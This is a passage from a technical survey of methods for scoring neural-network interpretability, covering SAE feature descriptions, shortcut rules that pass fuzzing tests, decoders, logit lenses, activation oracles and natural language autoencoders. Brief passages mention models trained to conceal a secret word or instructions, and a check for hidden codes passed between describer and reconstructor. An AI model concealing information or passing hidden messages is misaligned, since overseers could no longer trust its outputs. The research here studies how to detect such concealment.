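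No information disappears, because the opposite rotation $Q^{T}$ restores the original list. If $f$ is the part of the network up to this layer and $g$ is the rest, a modified network can undo the rotation before it continues:

$$g'(r) = g(Q^{T} r), \qquad g'(Q f(x)) = g(Q^{T} Q f(x)) = g(f(x))$$

The network with the rotated layer gives the same outputs as the original for every picture, but that layer had 80% fewer unique detectors. Partial rotations caused smaller drops, which grew with the angle.

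Bau and colleagues designed the experiment to test a claim from 2013 that single units are no easier to interpret than random combinations of units. If that were true, a rotation would change which concepts appear but not how many. The result contradicts the claim for this network and this list of concepts.

The experiment also shows that unit scores and probe accuracy measure different things. A linear probe can absorb the rotation into its weights, so it would be equally accurate on the rotated and original layers. A layer with few detectors may therefore still represent the concepts, but along directions that don't match any single unit. Bau and colleagues suspect that batch normalisation lowers the number of detectors by making it easier for the network to rotate its activations during training.

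### Mutual information

Overlap scores need outlined regions, which restricts them to pictures. In *ConceptTracer*, Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026) use scores that need only a yes-or-no label for each input. They tested these scores on TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables of data, with patient records from a hospital emergency department as inputs and diagnoses as concepts.

For neuron $i$ with activations $a_i$ and concept $j$ with labels $b_j$, the "saliency" is their normalised mutual information $\hat{I}$. This is 0 if the activation gives no information about the diagnosis, and it can be at most 1. The "selectivity" is one concept's share of the neuron's total saliency over all $C$ concepts (it has nothing to do with Hewitt and Liang's measure of the same name):

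$$\text{saliency}(a_i, b_j) = \hat{I}(a_i, b_j), \qquad \text{selectivity}(a_i, b_j) = \frac{\text{saliency}(a_i, b_j)}{\sum_{c=1}^{C} \text{saliency}(a_i, b_c)}$$

Mutual information needs no threshold, and it also detects a neuron whose activation drops when the diagnosis is present. Network Dissection would miss that neuron because it uses only the highest activations.

Selectivity depends on which concepts are on the list. Suppose a neuron has a saliency of 0.3 for heart failure and 0.1 for each of two other diagnoses. Its selectivity for heart failure is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. If the analyst adds five more diagnoses, each with a saliency of 0.1, the value drops to 0.3 although the neuron hasn't changed. Knauer and colleagues saw this effect, finding higher selectivity for the 24 broad groups of diagnoses than for the hundreds of narrower ones.

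They compared both scores with chance by shuffling the patients' labels many times. Each shuffle kept a patient's diagnoses together, which preserved how often illnesses occur together. After correction for the large number of pairs, fewer than 1% of the 4,608 neurons were significantly salient and selective for a specific diagnosis. This count is conservative and covers only the diagnoses on the list. The few neurons with the best combinations of the two scores came from early, middle and late layers.

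### Features with written descriptions

In language models, single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is that these models represent more concepts than a layer has neurons, so the concepts have to share them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an auxiliary network that tries to separate them again. It converts a layer's activations $h$ into a much longer list of feature activations $f_i$, then rebuilds the original from them:

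$$f_i = \max\big(0,\ w_i \cdot (h - b) + c_i\big), \qquad \hat{h} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i\, d_i$$

The vector $w_i$ and constant $c_i$ determine when feature $i$ fires, and $d_i$ is the direction the feature adds to the reconstruction $\hat{h}$. Training makes $\hat{h}$ resemble $h$ while keeping most of the $f_i$ at zero. The full set of features, called the SAE's dictionary, can contain millions of entries.

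Nobody has a labelled collection that covers millions of features, so researchers have a language model write the labels. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this procedure in 2023, using GPT-4 to describe neurons of the much older GPT-2. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues adapted it to SAEs in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024). They ran 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words) through the network and stored the feature activations. For each feature, they gave 40 short passages that activated it, with the active tokens marked, to Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available language model, which wrote a description. One feature fired on phrases such as "return to", "circle back" and "forced to retreat", and Llama described it as words for movement or change, often a return or reversal.

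A second language model, the scorer, then tests the description on other passages. In simulation, it reads the description and predicts how strongly the feature fires on every token. With true activations $a_{st}$ for token $t$ of passage $s$, predictions $\hat{a}_{st}$, and averages $\bar{a}$ and $\bar{\hat{a}}$ over all tokens, the score is the correlation

$$r = \frac{\sum_{s,t} (a_{st} - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_{st} - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_{s,t} (a_{st} - \bar{a})^2}\ \sqrt{\sum_{s,t} (\hat{a}_{st} - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

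A description scores 1 if it leads to perfect predictions and about 0 if the predictions are useless. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so the score doesn't drop if all the predictions are too high by the same factor.

Paulo and colleagues prefer simpler tests, on the grounds that most of an SAE feature's behaviour is a matter of whether it fires at all. In detection, the scorer reads a passage and decides whether it activates the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens have marks around them, and the scorer decides whether the marked tokens fit the description. A common way to score either test is balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on activating and non-activating passages:

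$$\text{BA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(P(\text{yes} \mid \text{active}) + P(\text{no} \mid \text{inactive})\big)$$

If the scorer accepts 17 of 20 activating passages and rejects 4 of 5 non-activating ones, its score is the average of the two rates, (0.85 + 0.80)/2 = 0.825. A scorer that always answered "yes" would be right on 80% of these passages but score only 0.5.

A description that names the right words but not the contexts where they matter can do well at fuzzing but worse at detection. Paulo and colleagues also tried two scores that take less compute. Surprisal measures how much the description helps a language model predict the text of activating passages, and embedding compares numerical summaries of the description and the passage. The team then had people rate from 1 to 4 how well 81 descriptions fitted passages, and correlated the ratings with each score.

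| Score | Rank correlation with human ratings | Cost per 100,000 features (US dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.69 | 676 |
| Simulation | 0.60 | 3,600 |
| Detection | 0.59 | 588 |
| Surprisal | 0.34 | not given |
| Embedding | 0.32 | 50 |

The costs are estimates for 100 passages per feature. Simulation costs far more (18,700 dollars) when the model must write out a prediction for each token.

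The choice of passages affects all of these scores. Descriptions based only on the strongest activations tend to be short and specific, but they fit weaker activations less well. A test that uses only the strongest activations doesn't detect this poorer fit. To include weaker activations, Paulo and colleagues drew their 100 activating test passages in equal numbers from each tenth of the feature's range of activations.

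### Rules that never read the description

A high score is evidence for a description only if the scorer needed the description to get it. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined the test passages and found that simple rules could often pass without the description.

Most of the data came from Neuronpedia, a public website that stores SAE features, their descriptions and past scoring runs. Chen took 500 random features from an SAE for GPT-2 small, with 1,001 fuzzing runs by language models. Each feature had 20 activating passages and 5 non-activating ones. The website had cut the activating passages to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, so the peak was on the centre token in 91.3% of them. In these passages, the fuzzing software marks the most active tokens, nearly always including the centre one. In the non-activating passages, it picks positions at random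 but restarts the random number generator from the same seed each time, so the marks fall in the same places in every passage and almost never on the centre.

Chen's rule is to answer "yes" whenever the centre token has a mark. It uses neither the description nor the words of the passage, yet its balanced accuracy was 0.979, compared with an average of 0.838 for the language models on the same items. Another rule used only the number of marks, which averaged 3.6 in non-activating passages and 1.9 in activating ones, and it reached 0.969.

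Chen also derives the highest score that any such rule can reach. Let $P_+$ and $P_-$ be the distributions of marks in activating and non-activating passages, and let $\text{TV}$ be the total variation distance between them, which is 0 if they are the same and 1 if they have nothing in common. For any rule $g$ that uses only the marks,

$$\text{BA}(g) \le \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + \text{TV}(P_+, P_-)\big)$$

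If the software placed marks in both kinds of passage according to the same distribution, these rules would score 0.5, the same as guessing.

The figure of 0.979 depends on reconstructed marks, because Neuronpedia stores the passages, activations and verdicts but not the marks shown to the language models. Chen rebuilt the marks from the software's code and had to infer which version the website had used. A wrong seed would change where the marks fall in the non-activating passages. If those positions are drawn at random instead, the centre rule scores 0.880 and beats the language models on 523 of the 1,001 runs, too few to rule out chance. The mark-counting rule's result is more certain, because the rule doesn't use positions and the stored activations determine the number of marks.

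Current versions of delphi, the software that Paulo and colleagues released, no longer centre the passages by default. But they mark the same position in every non-activating passage, and a rule based on that position scored 0.978 on items that Chen built with the software. In 27 newer Neuronpedia runs, on 12 features of another model, the centre rule scored 0.552, barely better than guessing, while a rule that counts marks scored 0.981 and the language models scored 0.794. SAEBench, a collection of tests for SAEs, shows its detection passages without marks, so these rules cannot be applied to them.

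Centred passages also inflate simulation scores. If a feature fires equally strongly on the centre token of 20 passages and not at all in 5 others of the same length, predicting "active" for every centre token and "inactive" for every other token gives a correlation of 0.89. On the 500 real features, this constant prediction averaged 0.732.

In the data that OpenAI released in 2023, the problem is the mixture of passages. For each neuron, the files list the five most strongly activating passages first. Predicting activity on all tokens of those five, and none elsewhere, gave an average correlation of 0.227 over 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's published simulations. Chen found this rule only after looking at the data, and GPT-4 never saw the order of the passages. But the comparison shows that a simulator can score well by telling active passages from inactive ones, without knowing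 which tokens matter. Chen separates the two abilities by splitting the score into two parts:

$$r = \underbrace{\eta\,\hat{\eta}\,r_b}_{\text{between passages}} + \underbrace{r_w\sqrt{(1-\eta^2)(1-\hat{\eta}^2)}}_{\text{within passages}}$$

Here $r_w$ is the correlation within passages and $r_b$ is the correlation between passage averages. $\eta^2$ is the share of the variation in true activations that lies between passages, and $\hat{\eta}^2$ is the same share for the predictions. On the OpenAI data $\eta$ averages 0.288, so a predictor that gave each passage's true average throughout that passage would also have beaten GPT-4.

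These results don't prove that the language models used the shortcuts. For the first 50 features, Chen looked at the 16 passages where the centre rule gives the wrong answer. Three language models each accepted 9 or 10 of the 11 activating passages without a mark on the centre, and rejected all 5 non-activating passages with one. Sixteen passages are too few to tell whether the models used the shortcuts, and the models' accuracy did rise somewhat on features where counting marks worked better. The stored scores have lost their value as absolute numbers, because 0.838 is no evidence for a description when a rule that ignores the description gets 0.969.

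### A test without the centre cue

To see whether descriptions help at all, Chen cut new 64-token passages from ordinary web text, with the peak activation at a random position. Each of the 49 features normally had five activating passages and five random ones. Predictions that put the peak at the same position for every feature correlated only 0.015 with the true activations, even with the best position chosen afterwards.

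The main scorer was Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a set of listed answers and doesn't generate text. Given the real descriptions, it reached an average correlation of 0.331, mostly from ranking tokens within passages (0.285) and little from telling passages apart (0.045). A control, similar to Hewitt and Liang's random tags, shuffled the descriptions so that each feature had another feature's. The correlation then fell to 0.013, which is good evidence that the real descriptions contain some true information about when the features fire.

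Jev's maker has not disclosed its design or training data, so outsiders can't fully examine the scorer behind the main result. Chen treats Jev as proof that a scorer can pass the test and does not recommend it over others. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, also did better with real descriptions (0.194) than with shuffled ones (0.019), but it did no better than a rule that picks the best position for each feature after seeing the answers. The new passages test only simulation. Chen worked out how to place marks so that they would give no clues in fuzzing, but didn't build or run such a test.

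For the same 49 features, Jev's scores had been higher on Neuronpedia's centred passages, at 0.478. The longer passages and the different mix of active and inactive ones may explain part of the drop. The order of the features changed less, with a rank correlation of 0.732 between the two sets of scores. Chen tested whether the centre cue had reordered the features, using rules fixed in advance, and did not find that it had, but a test with one scorer and 49 features could easily miss a moderate effect. Published comparisons between features may therefore be more reliable than the scores themselves. Chen recommends reporting every score alongside that of the best rule that ignores the description.

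### One score for a whole dictionary

Researchers usually score a sample $F$ of features and take the plain average,

$$S = \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{i \in F} s_i$$

as the score of the dictionary, and of the layer if the SAE covers one layer. Network Dissection doesn't average but counts concepts, so ten units that detect dogs add no more to a layer's score than one. In an average, each of ten similar features counts separately.

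Paulo and colleagues found that SAE features scored well above neurons, that larger dictionaries scored higher, and that the first few layers scored lower than the rest. These comparisons depend on the set-up. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) found, in Chen's summary, that settings such as the text corpus and the choice of sampled examples moved scores more than the SAE's architecture did. It also measures detection and fuzzing by AUROC, so its scores are not directly comparable with balanced accuracies. Averages also leave out features that never fire on the sample, because there are no activating passages for them. In a dictionary of 131,000 features, Paulo and colleagues found that about 15% in each layer never fired over 10 million tokens. Another reason for caution, cited by Chen, is that SAEs trained on random networks also score well.

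Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, object to the equal weights. They start from the view that a dictionary is meant to provide "atomic interpretable units", basic parts that an explanation can refer to without breaking them down further. Ideally, features and concepts would match one to one. The dictionary should also cover all the concepts, contain no unused features, and activate only a few features per input.

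A high average score doesn't guarantee that each feature has a single meaning. Zhang and Wang imagine a feature that activates on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles. Suppose each accounts for half of the activating passages, and the scorer applies descriptions perfectly. The description "mentions of Socrates" then correctly classifies half of the activating passages and all of the non-activating ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.75. "Mentions of Socrates or Los Angeles" scores 1.0, so an accurate list of unrelated meanings can score as well in detection as a single concept. If Socrates produced all the strongest activations, a test restricted to those would give the incomplete description a perfect score.

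Features also differ greatly in how much they contribute. Zhang and Wang define a feature's dominance on an input as its share of the total activation,

$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_{j} |f_j(x)|}$$

and average this over inputs. In the SAEs they examined, with 4,000 to 128,000 features each, the ten that fired most often contributed a median of 7.8% of the activation. In some SAEs they contributed more than 30%. Take a dictionary of 1,000 features in which 990 score 0.9 and ten score 0.5, and let those ten carry 30% of the activation. The plain average is 0.896, but weighting each feature by its dominance gives 0.78.

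Zhang and Wang replaced yes-or-no questions with a ranking task to measure whether dominant features are harder to describe. A language model is given the description and three passages, one each from the low, middle and high third of the feature's activations, and ranks the passages by activation. A feature's score is the share of questions in which the whole order is correct, which would happen one time in six by guessing. They checked the method on 80 artificial features by comparing the correct description with one that swapped the middle and high activations. The ranking test gave the correct description a higher score for all 80 features, while yes-or-no scoring did so for at most 22, because both descriptions match on when the feature fires.

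Across more than 600 SAEs, the most dominant quarter of features averaged 61.8% and the others 64.1%. This small gap appeared in 65% of the SAEs, and it was not significant for two of the seven architectures, where the dominant features scored slightly higher. Zhang and Wang conclude that dominant features are more likely to mix meanings. The ranking test supports this only indirectly, because a feature with one clear meaning may still vary in strength for reasons that a short description leaves out. Their test on 210 SAEs trained on artificial data is more direct, because they knew the true concepts and needed no language model as judge. Dominant features were again less likely to fire for only one concept.

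Scoring features one at a time also misses near-duplicates. Zhang and Wang compared the directions $d_i$ that features add to the reconstruction and treated two features as redundant if the cosine similarity of their directions was at least 0.7. In the median SAE, the most dominant quarter of features had 1.64 times the average number of redundant partners. In one pair, from an SAE for the small language model Pythia-160M, one feature fired on "the" at 316 positions and the other on possessives such as "whose" at 57, with only 7 positions in common. A description of either could easily pass detection and fuzzing. But the two features had much the same effect on the output. When Zhang and Wang added each feature's direction to the model's activations in 18 prompts where neither had fired, both made "aim" more likely as the next word, by similar amounts.

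### Effects on the output

Overlap, mutual information, simulation, detection, fuzzing and the ranking test all compare a feature's activation with its inputs, and none of them tests the feature's effect on the network's output. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature in Gemma 2 9B, an open language model, that makes the model produce words connected with reputation. They found no simple description of the passages that activate it, and its detection score was 0.6.

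For such cases they propose intervention scoring. The researcher has the model continue a set of prompts normally, then again while artificially altering the feature's activation. A scorer reads the text and estimates how likely the description $z$ is. With $\mathcal{G}(x)$ for normal continuations of prompt $x$ and $\mathcal{G}_I(x)$ for altered ones, the score is

$$S = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathbb{E}_{i \sim \mathcal{G}_I(x)}[\log p(z \mid i)] - \mathbb{E}_{g \sim \mathcal{G}(x)}[\log p(z \mid g)]\Big]$$

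If the altered text makes the description "words about reputation" ten times as probable, the score is $\log 10$, or about 2.3. Every comparison has to use the same intervention strength, because a strong enough intervention makes a model repeat one word endlessly, and that output is easy to describe. Paulo and colleagues measure strength by how much the intervention changes the next-token probabilities.

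In one late layer, intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores. So a feature that seems hard to explain from its inputs may still have a clear effect, and discarding it for a low fuzzing score would be a mistake.

The FADE framework tests a feature's description against both the inputs that activate the feature and the feature's effect on the output. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes four metrics, three of which concern the inputs. "Clarity" measures whether a language model can use the description to write texts that activate the feature. "Responsiveness" compares the feature's activation on such texts with its activation on random ones, and "purity" measures whether the feature stays inactive on unrelated texts. The fourth metric, "faithfulness", measures how strongly changing the feature shifts the output in the direction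 that the description implies.

Golimblevskaia and colleagues applied the four scores to transcoders, which resemble SAEs but imitate the computation of one part of a layer instead of reconstructing its activations. Faithfulness was low for every method of writing descriptions and rose only in later layers. Golimblevskaia and colleagues think that other features compensate when the experimenter changes only one, so the descriptions may not be at fault, and they suggest changing groups of features together. They also describe a feature that fires on words such as "on" and on certain verbs but mainly makes the model write "the basis of" or "based on", an effect that a description of its inputs alone would miss.

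Researchers also measure the effect of a whole dictionary, by replacing a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and letting the model continue. With $CE$ for the model's loss in predicting the next token, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeSAE*, use two standard measures:

$$\Delta CE = CE_{\text{recon}} - CE_{\text{original}}, \qquad \text{Recovered} = 1 - \frac{CE_{\text{recon}} - CE_{\text{original}}}{CE_{\text{zero}} - CE_{\text{original}}}$$

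$CE_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss after deleting the activations. If the loss is normally 3.0 and rises to 3.1 with the reconstruction and to 10.0 after deletion, the dictionary recovers 98.6% of the layer's contribution to prediction.

Zeng and colleagues report a value above 100% for their own SAE, which picks a different layer for each token. With 64 active features, the loss was 0.20 lower than the original model's. They attribute this to the reconstruction removing parts of the activations that don't help the prediction. However, their method chooses the layer that matters most for the actual next token, so the choice may leak some information about the right answer. The two measures also don't assess descriptions of the features, so a dictionary could recover the model's predictions completely even if nobody could say what any of its features stands for.

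## Decoding a hidden layer into pictures or sentences

Probes and unit scores need a list of concepts, and SAE scores need a dictionary of features. Another way to inspect a layer is to train a second network, a decoder, that turns the layer's activations into a picture or text. People can look at the result directly, and a score can measure how much of the input or the activations it preserves. The main difficulty is that the decoder may add its own knowledge to the result.

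### Rebuilding the input

Schneider and Vlachos (2020), in *Explaining Neural Networks by Decoding Layer Activations*, freeze a trained image classifier and train a decoder to rebuild each picture $X$ from the activations $L(X)$ of one layer. They call the combination ClaDec, for "classifier-decoder". If the layer has lost the pattern on a handbag, the rebuilt handbag comes out plain.

Decoders also blur pictures for reasons unrelated to the classifier. To distinguish detail lost by the decoder from detail lost by the classifier, Schneider and Vlachos train a reference autoencoder with the same architecture, in which the encoder and decoder learn together to rebuild the picture. If a detail is missing from both reconstructions, the decoder may have lost it. If only the reference preserves it, the classifier probably discarded it.

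ClaDec's reconstructions should be worse overall than the reference's but better in the respects that matter for the task. As a linear example, suppose each input consists of two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the network can pass on only one number. If $x_1$ varies much more than $x_2$, the reference keeps mostly $x_1$, because that minimizes the average error. A model trained on a task that depends on $x_2$ keeps $x_2$, so its decoder restores $x_2$ well and $x_1$ badly.

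The main experiments used Fashion-MNIST, 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. Schneider and Vlachos measured the reconstruction loss as the squared error summed over pixels. They also trained a new classifier on the reconstructions alone, reasoning that a faithful explanation of a good classifier should help with the same task.

| Layer decoded | Loss, ClaDec | Loss, reference | New classifier's accuracy, ClaDec | New classifier's accuracy, reference |
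|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth from last | 3.61 | 2.62 | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| Third from last | 3.63 | 2.64 | 89.3% | 89.2% |
| Second from last | 6.08 | 3.34 | 89.5% | 88.9% |
| Last | 28.07 | 7.28 | 90.4% | 84.5% |

ClaDec's pictures are further from the originals at every layer, yet at the last layer they are much easier to classify. This is a modest result, because the last layer has only ten numbers, one score per class. The decoder can draw a typical member of the predicted class, and the new classifier can recognise it. The new classifier's accuracy equals the original classifier's 90.4%, which shows that decoding preserved the network's answer but doesn't explain how the network reached it.

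An extended version adds a term for how well the frozen classifier $CL$ classifies the reconstruction $\hat{X}$:

$$\text{Loss} = (1-\alpha)\sum_i (X_i - \hat{X}_i)^2 + \alpha \cdot \text{Loss}(CL(\hat{X}))$$

(The formula printed in the paper swaps $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$, but the reported results follow the version given here.) Schneider and Vlachos measure interpretability by reconstruction loss, assuming that people understand pictures more easily when they resemble the training data. For the second-to-last layer, raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 0.9 increases the reconstruction loss by only 12%, to 6.81, and raises the new classifier's accuracy from 89.5% to 90.9%. At $\alpha = 0.99$ the loss is 10.2 and the accuracy is 91.3%. At $\alpha = 1$ the loss is 235 and the pictures become unrecognisable black and white patterns, although the accuracy is still 91.1%. These accuracies exceed the original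 classifier's, so the networks trained afterwards must account for some of the performance.

The rebuilt handbags look generic, and Schneider and Vlachos suggest this is because the network learns "prototypical" examples. A simpler explanation is the decoder's squared-error loss. The decoder that minimises it outputs the average of all pictures that produce the same activations, and an average of many handbags looks generic even if nothing in the classifier represents a typical handbag. A detail missing from the rebuilt picture may still be in the layer, in a form that this decoder can't use, like the encrypted message in Xu and colleagues' example.

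A good picture doesn't show that the classifier has learned anything. Decoding an untrained classifier gave a lower reconstruction loss than decoding the fully trained one (5.45 against 6.08). Schneider and Vlachos say this is because random projections preserve much of their input's structure, while training discards information the task doesn't need.

### Realistic pictures and lost accuracy

A blurred average can be hard to read. Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Diagnosing Vulnerability under Adversarial Attacks*, avoid blur with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator $G$ produces pictures and a discriminator $D$ tries to tell them from real ones. Their method, InterpretGAN, trains one generator per layer. The generator receives the layer's activations $l$, and its objective has an extra term that rewards mutual information between the generated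 picture and the classifier's answer $f(x)$:

$$\min_G \max_D\; \mathbb{E}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}[\log(1 - D(G(l)))] - \lambda\, I(G(l), f(x))$$

Mutual information is too hard to compute here, so Zheng and colleagues feed the generated picture back into the classifier and reward the generator if the classification stays the same. The generator doesn't have to reproduce the original picture. In a network that classifies faces by gender, a woman's hat turns into hair in the pictures from deeper layers, and a microphone in front of a man's mouth disappears. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the network filters out irrelevant features. But the generator has to draw a plausible face whatever the layer contains, so the hair may come from the generator rather than the layer.

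They used the method to study adversarial examples, inputs with small changes designed to make a classifier fail. When they attacked a picture of the digit 0, the generated pictures moved towards a 6 from layer to layer. To put a number on this, they fed the pictures generated from layer $i$ back into the classifier, measured the accuracy $Acc_i$ against the true labels, and defined the layer's vulnerability as the drop from the layer before:

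$$Vul_i = Acc_{i-1} - Acc_i, \qquad Vul_1 = 1 - Acc_1$$

The table gives the results for attacked images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. "Robust" refers to a network trained on adversarial examples.

| Layer | Accuracy, ordinary | Drop | Accuracy, robust | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional 1 | 52.6% | 47.4 | 95.1% | 4.9 |
| Convolutional 2 | 26.3% | 26.3 | 94.0% | 1.1 |
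| Convolutional 3 | 21.6% | 4.7 | 93.9% | 0.1 |
| Convolutional 4 | 9.9% | 11.7 | 92.6% | 1.3 |
| Fully connected 1 | 4.3% | 5.6 | 90.1% | 2.5 |
| Fully connected 2 | 3.0% | 1.3 | 90.0% | 0.1 |
| Fully connected 3 | 3.5% | −0.5 | 89.5% | 0.5 |

Zheng and colleagues infer that information loss causes these drops in accuracy, because the four layers with the largest drops either change the format of the activations or contain max pooling, which keeps only the largest of every four values. The attack changed which value was the largest in 40.9% of cases in the first pooling layer and 18.1% in the second. Another possible cause is that the generator for the first layer processes the activations through several convolutional layers of its own, which the attack may also fool. A reference like the one in ClaDec would help show how much of the 47.4-point drop is due to the classifier.

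Zheng and colleagues therefore replaced max pooling with average pooling. On MNIST, this raised the robust network's accuracy under a 100-step attack from 82.0% to 87.5%. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, they compared the two kinds of pooling directly in two architectures, without using the GAN. Average pooling raised accuracy by 0.9 to 2.3 percentage points under four attacks. The improvement is consistent but modest, and it doesn't establish that information loss is the reason, since average pooling also reduces four values to one.

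### Selecting pixels instead of drawing them

EXP-CAM, a more recent method, can't invent a hat or a handbag, because it only removes parts of the input. Suhail, Anand and Sethi (2025), in *EXP-CAM*, train a small network for each image to produce a mask $m$ of zeros and ones. Multiplying the image by the mask gives the explanation $e = m \odot x$. The main term of the loss compares the activations $\phi_\ell$ that the frozen classifier produces for the image and for the explanation, at several layers:

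$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{act}} = \sum_\ell \alpha_\ell\, d\big(\phi_\ell(x), \phi_\ell(e)\big)$$

Other terms keep the classifier's output the same, penalise every pixel that remains, and discourage isolated specks. Another term fills the removed area with random noise and requires the same answer, so the remaining pixels must be enough on their own. When Suhail and colleagues trained with only the activation-matching losses, the mask kept nearly the whole image. In one example without the pixel penalty, the mask grew to cover the whole object.

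For one photograph of a dog, the mask kept about 5% of the pixels, and the classifier's confidence rose from 0.26 to 0.53. The background had been lowering the confidence, so the explanation doesn't exactly reproduce the network's behaviour on the full image. In another example, the mask kept the dog's leash along with the dog, which suggests that the classifier relies on leashes.

The size of the mask depends on the analyst's settings. Suhail and colleagues gave the pixel penalty a weight of 5.3 for a jackfruit and 80 for a window shade, so masks from different images can't be compared as scores. Matching many layers at once also doesn't show what any one layer holds. ClaDec is better suited to showing that, although its pictures need to be interpreted with more caution.

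### From activations to words

Researchers who study language models can decode activations into the model's own vocabulary. A language model holds a list of numbers for each token, which every layer updates. At the end, it multiplies the list by a matrix $W_U$ to get a score for each possible next token. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies this final step to the activations $h_\ell$ of an earlier layer:

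$$p_\ell = \text{softmax}(W_U\, h_\ell)$$

The logit lens requires no training and outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The later tuned lens adds a trained linear map for each layer, giving $p_\ell = \text{softmax}(W_U(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell))$, because earlier layers don't use quite the same format as the last one. Training minimizes the distance between $p_\ell$ and the model's final probabilities, and this distance also serves as a score. Both methods give single tokens, so they might produce "Paris" but not a statement about Paris.

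Patchscopes (Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2024) produces longer text, also without training. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes the method as follows. The researcher takes the activation of one token from the model under study, the target, and inserts it into a second run of a language model, which completes a prompt such as "The name of the city is". The reported number is the accuracy on questions with known answers. Usually the researcher tries every layer of the second model as the insertion point and counts a success if the right answer appears in any of the outputs, so a model with 32 layers gets 32 attempts at each question.

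LatentQA (Pan and colleagues, 2024) trains the second model, here called the describer, to answer a question given the target's activations from one layer at every token. The training data come from conversations in which an instruction tells the assistant how to behave, for example like a pirate. The researchers wrote the instructions, so they know the right answers. The score is again accuracy.

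Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, wanted a describer that could answer questions unlike those in its training. They used about a million examples from three kinds of task: LatentQA's questions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and predicting up to 20 tokens before or after the ones whose activations the describer receives. The prompt contains a placeholder for each activation $v_i$, and the method adds the activation to the describer's own state $h_i$ at that position, scaled to the same length:

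$$h_i' = h_i + \|h_i\|\,\frac{v_i}{\|v_i\|}$$

One test, Taboo, used models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads activations. On a task with secret instructions in code, it scored 59% against 52%. Karvonen and colleagues warn that an oracle often guesses and doesn't indicate when it is unsure.

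### A describer with a reconstructor

Training an oracle requires questions with known answers, and for most of what a layer may hold nobody knows the answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replace the answers with a reconstruction test. Their describer receives one activation $h$ and writes a text $z$ of up to about 500 tokens. A second model, the reconstructor, receives only the text and tries to recover the activation. The two train together to minimise

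$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\|h - AR(z)\|_2^2\,\big], \qquad z \sim AV(\cdot \mid h)$$

where $AV$ is the describer and $AR$ the reconstructor. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The describer learns by reinforcement, with a higher reward for texts that lead to better reconstructions.

The score is the fraction of variance explained,

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|_2^2}$$

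which is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always answering with the average activation $\bar{h}$, and 1 if it is always exactly right. If the average squared distance from $\bar{h}$ is 0.5 and the reconstruction error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. For three of Anthropic's Claude models, the trained systems reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. The readability comes mainly from a warm start, in which both models first train on pairs of activations and Claude-written summaries of the preceding text. The warm start alone gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues left it out of early experiments, some runs produced garbled text even as the FVE rose. The warm-start prompt instructed Claude to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point, rather than plainly summarize the text, so the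 descriptions sound like accounts of thought from the beginning.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the describer was passing on hidden codes. They paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French, and the FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstruction depends mostly on the meaning of the text. However, the descriptions make false claims about the input at a substantial rate, which did not fall during training. For example, the description of a text about Korean history mentioned a specific historical source that was not in the text. Broad claims about the topic were right more often than details. Deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to verify single claims.

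Claims about the model's computation are harder to check. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, calls a description "implausible" if it mentions dogs when the text is a baking recipe. It avoids calling the description false because nobody can rule out that it reflects the computation.

A describer could also reach a high FVE by repeating the input, because the reconstructor starts as a copy of the target's own first layers and could recompute the activation almost exactly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw descriptions that quote the input, although they trained on texts too long to repeat in full. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found a related problem in systems trained on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. After early gains, the descriptions became worse at revealing the period of a book and the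 method behind a mathematical answer, while reconstruction kept improving. FVE measures how much of the activation a text preserves, and only a small part of that may be useful to a reader.

### Whose knowledge is it?

A describer is itself a language model. When asked about an activation that encodes "United States", it can answer "dollar" because it has learned about currencies, whether or not the target model has. Li and colleagues ask whether descriptions contain "privileged" information, which they define as information accessible from the target's internal states but not from its inputs and outputs.

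They began with six sets of questions from earlier work, such as questions about a country's currency or an athlete's sport. For comparison, they gave the same kind of model the input text and the question, with no activations. For Llama 3.1 8B, the text-only model averaged 64%, the same as the LatentQA describer and well above Patchscopes at 38%. For Ministral 8B, the text-only model did best, averaging 68%, compared with 61% for LatentQA and 27% for Patchscopes.

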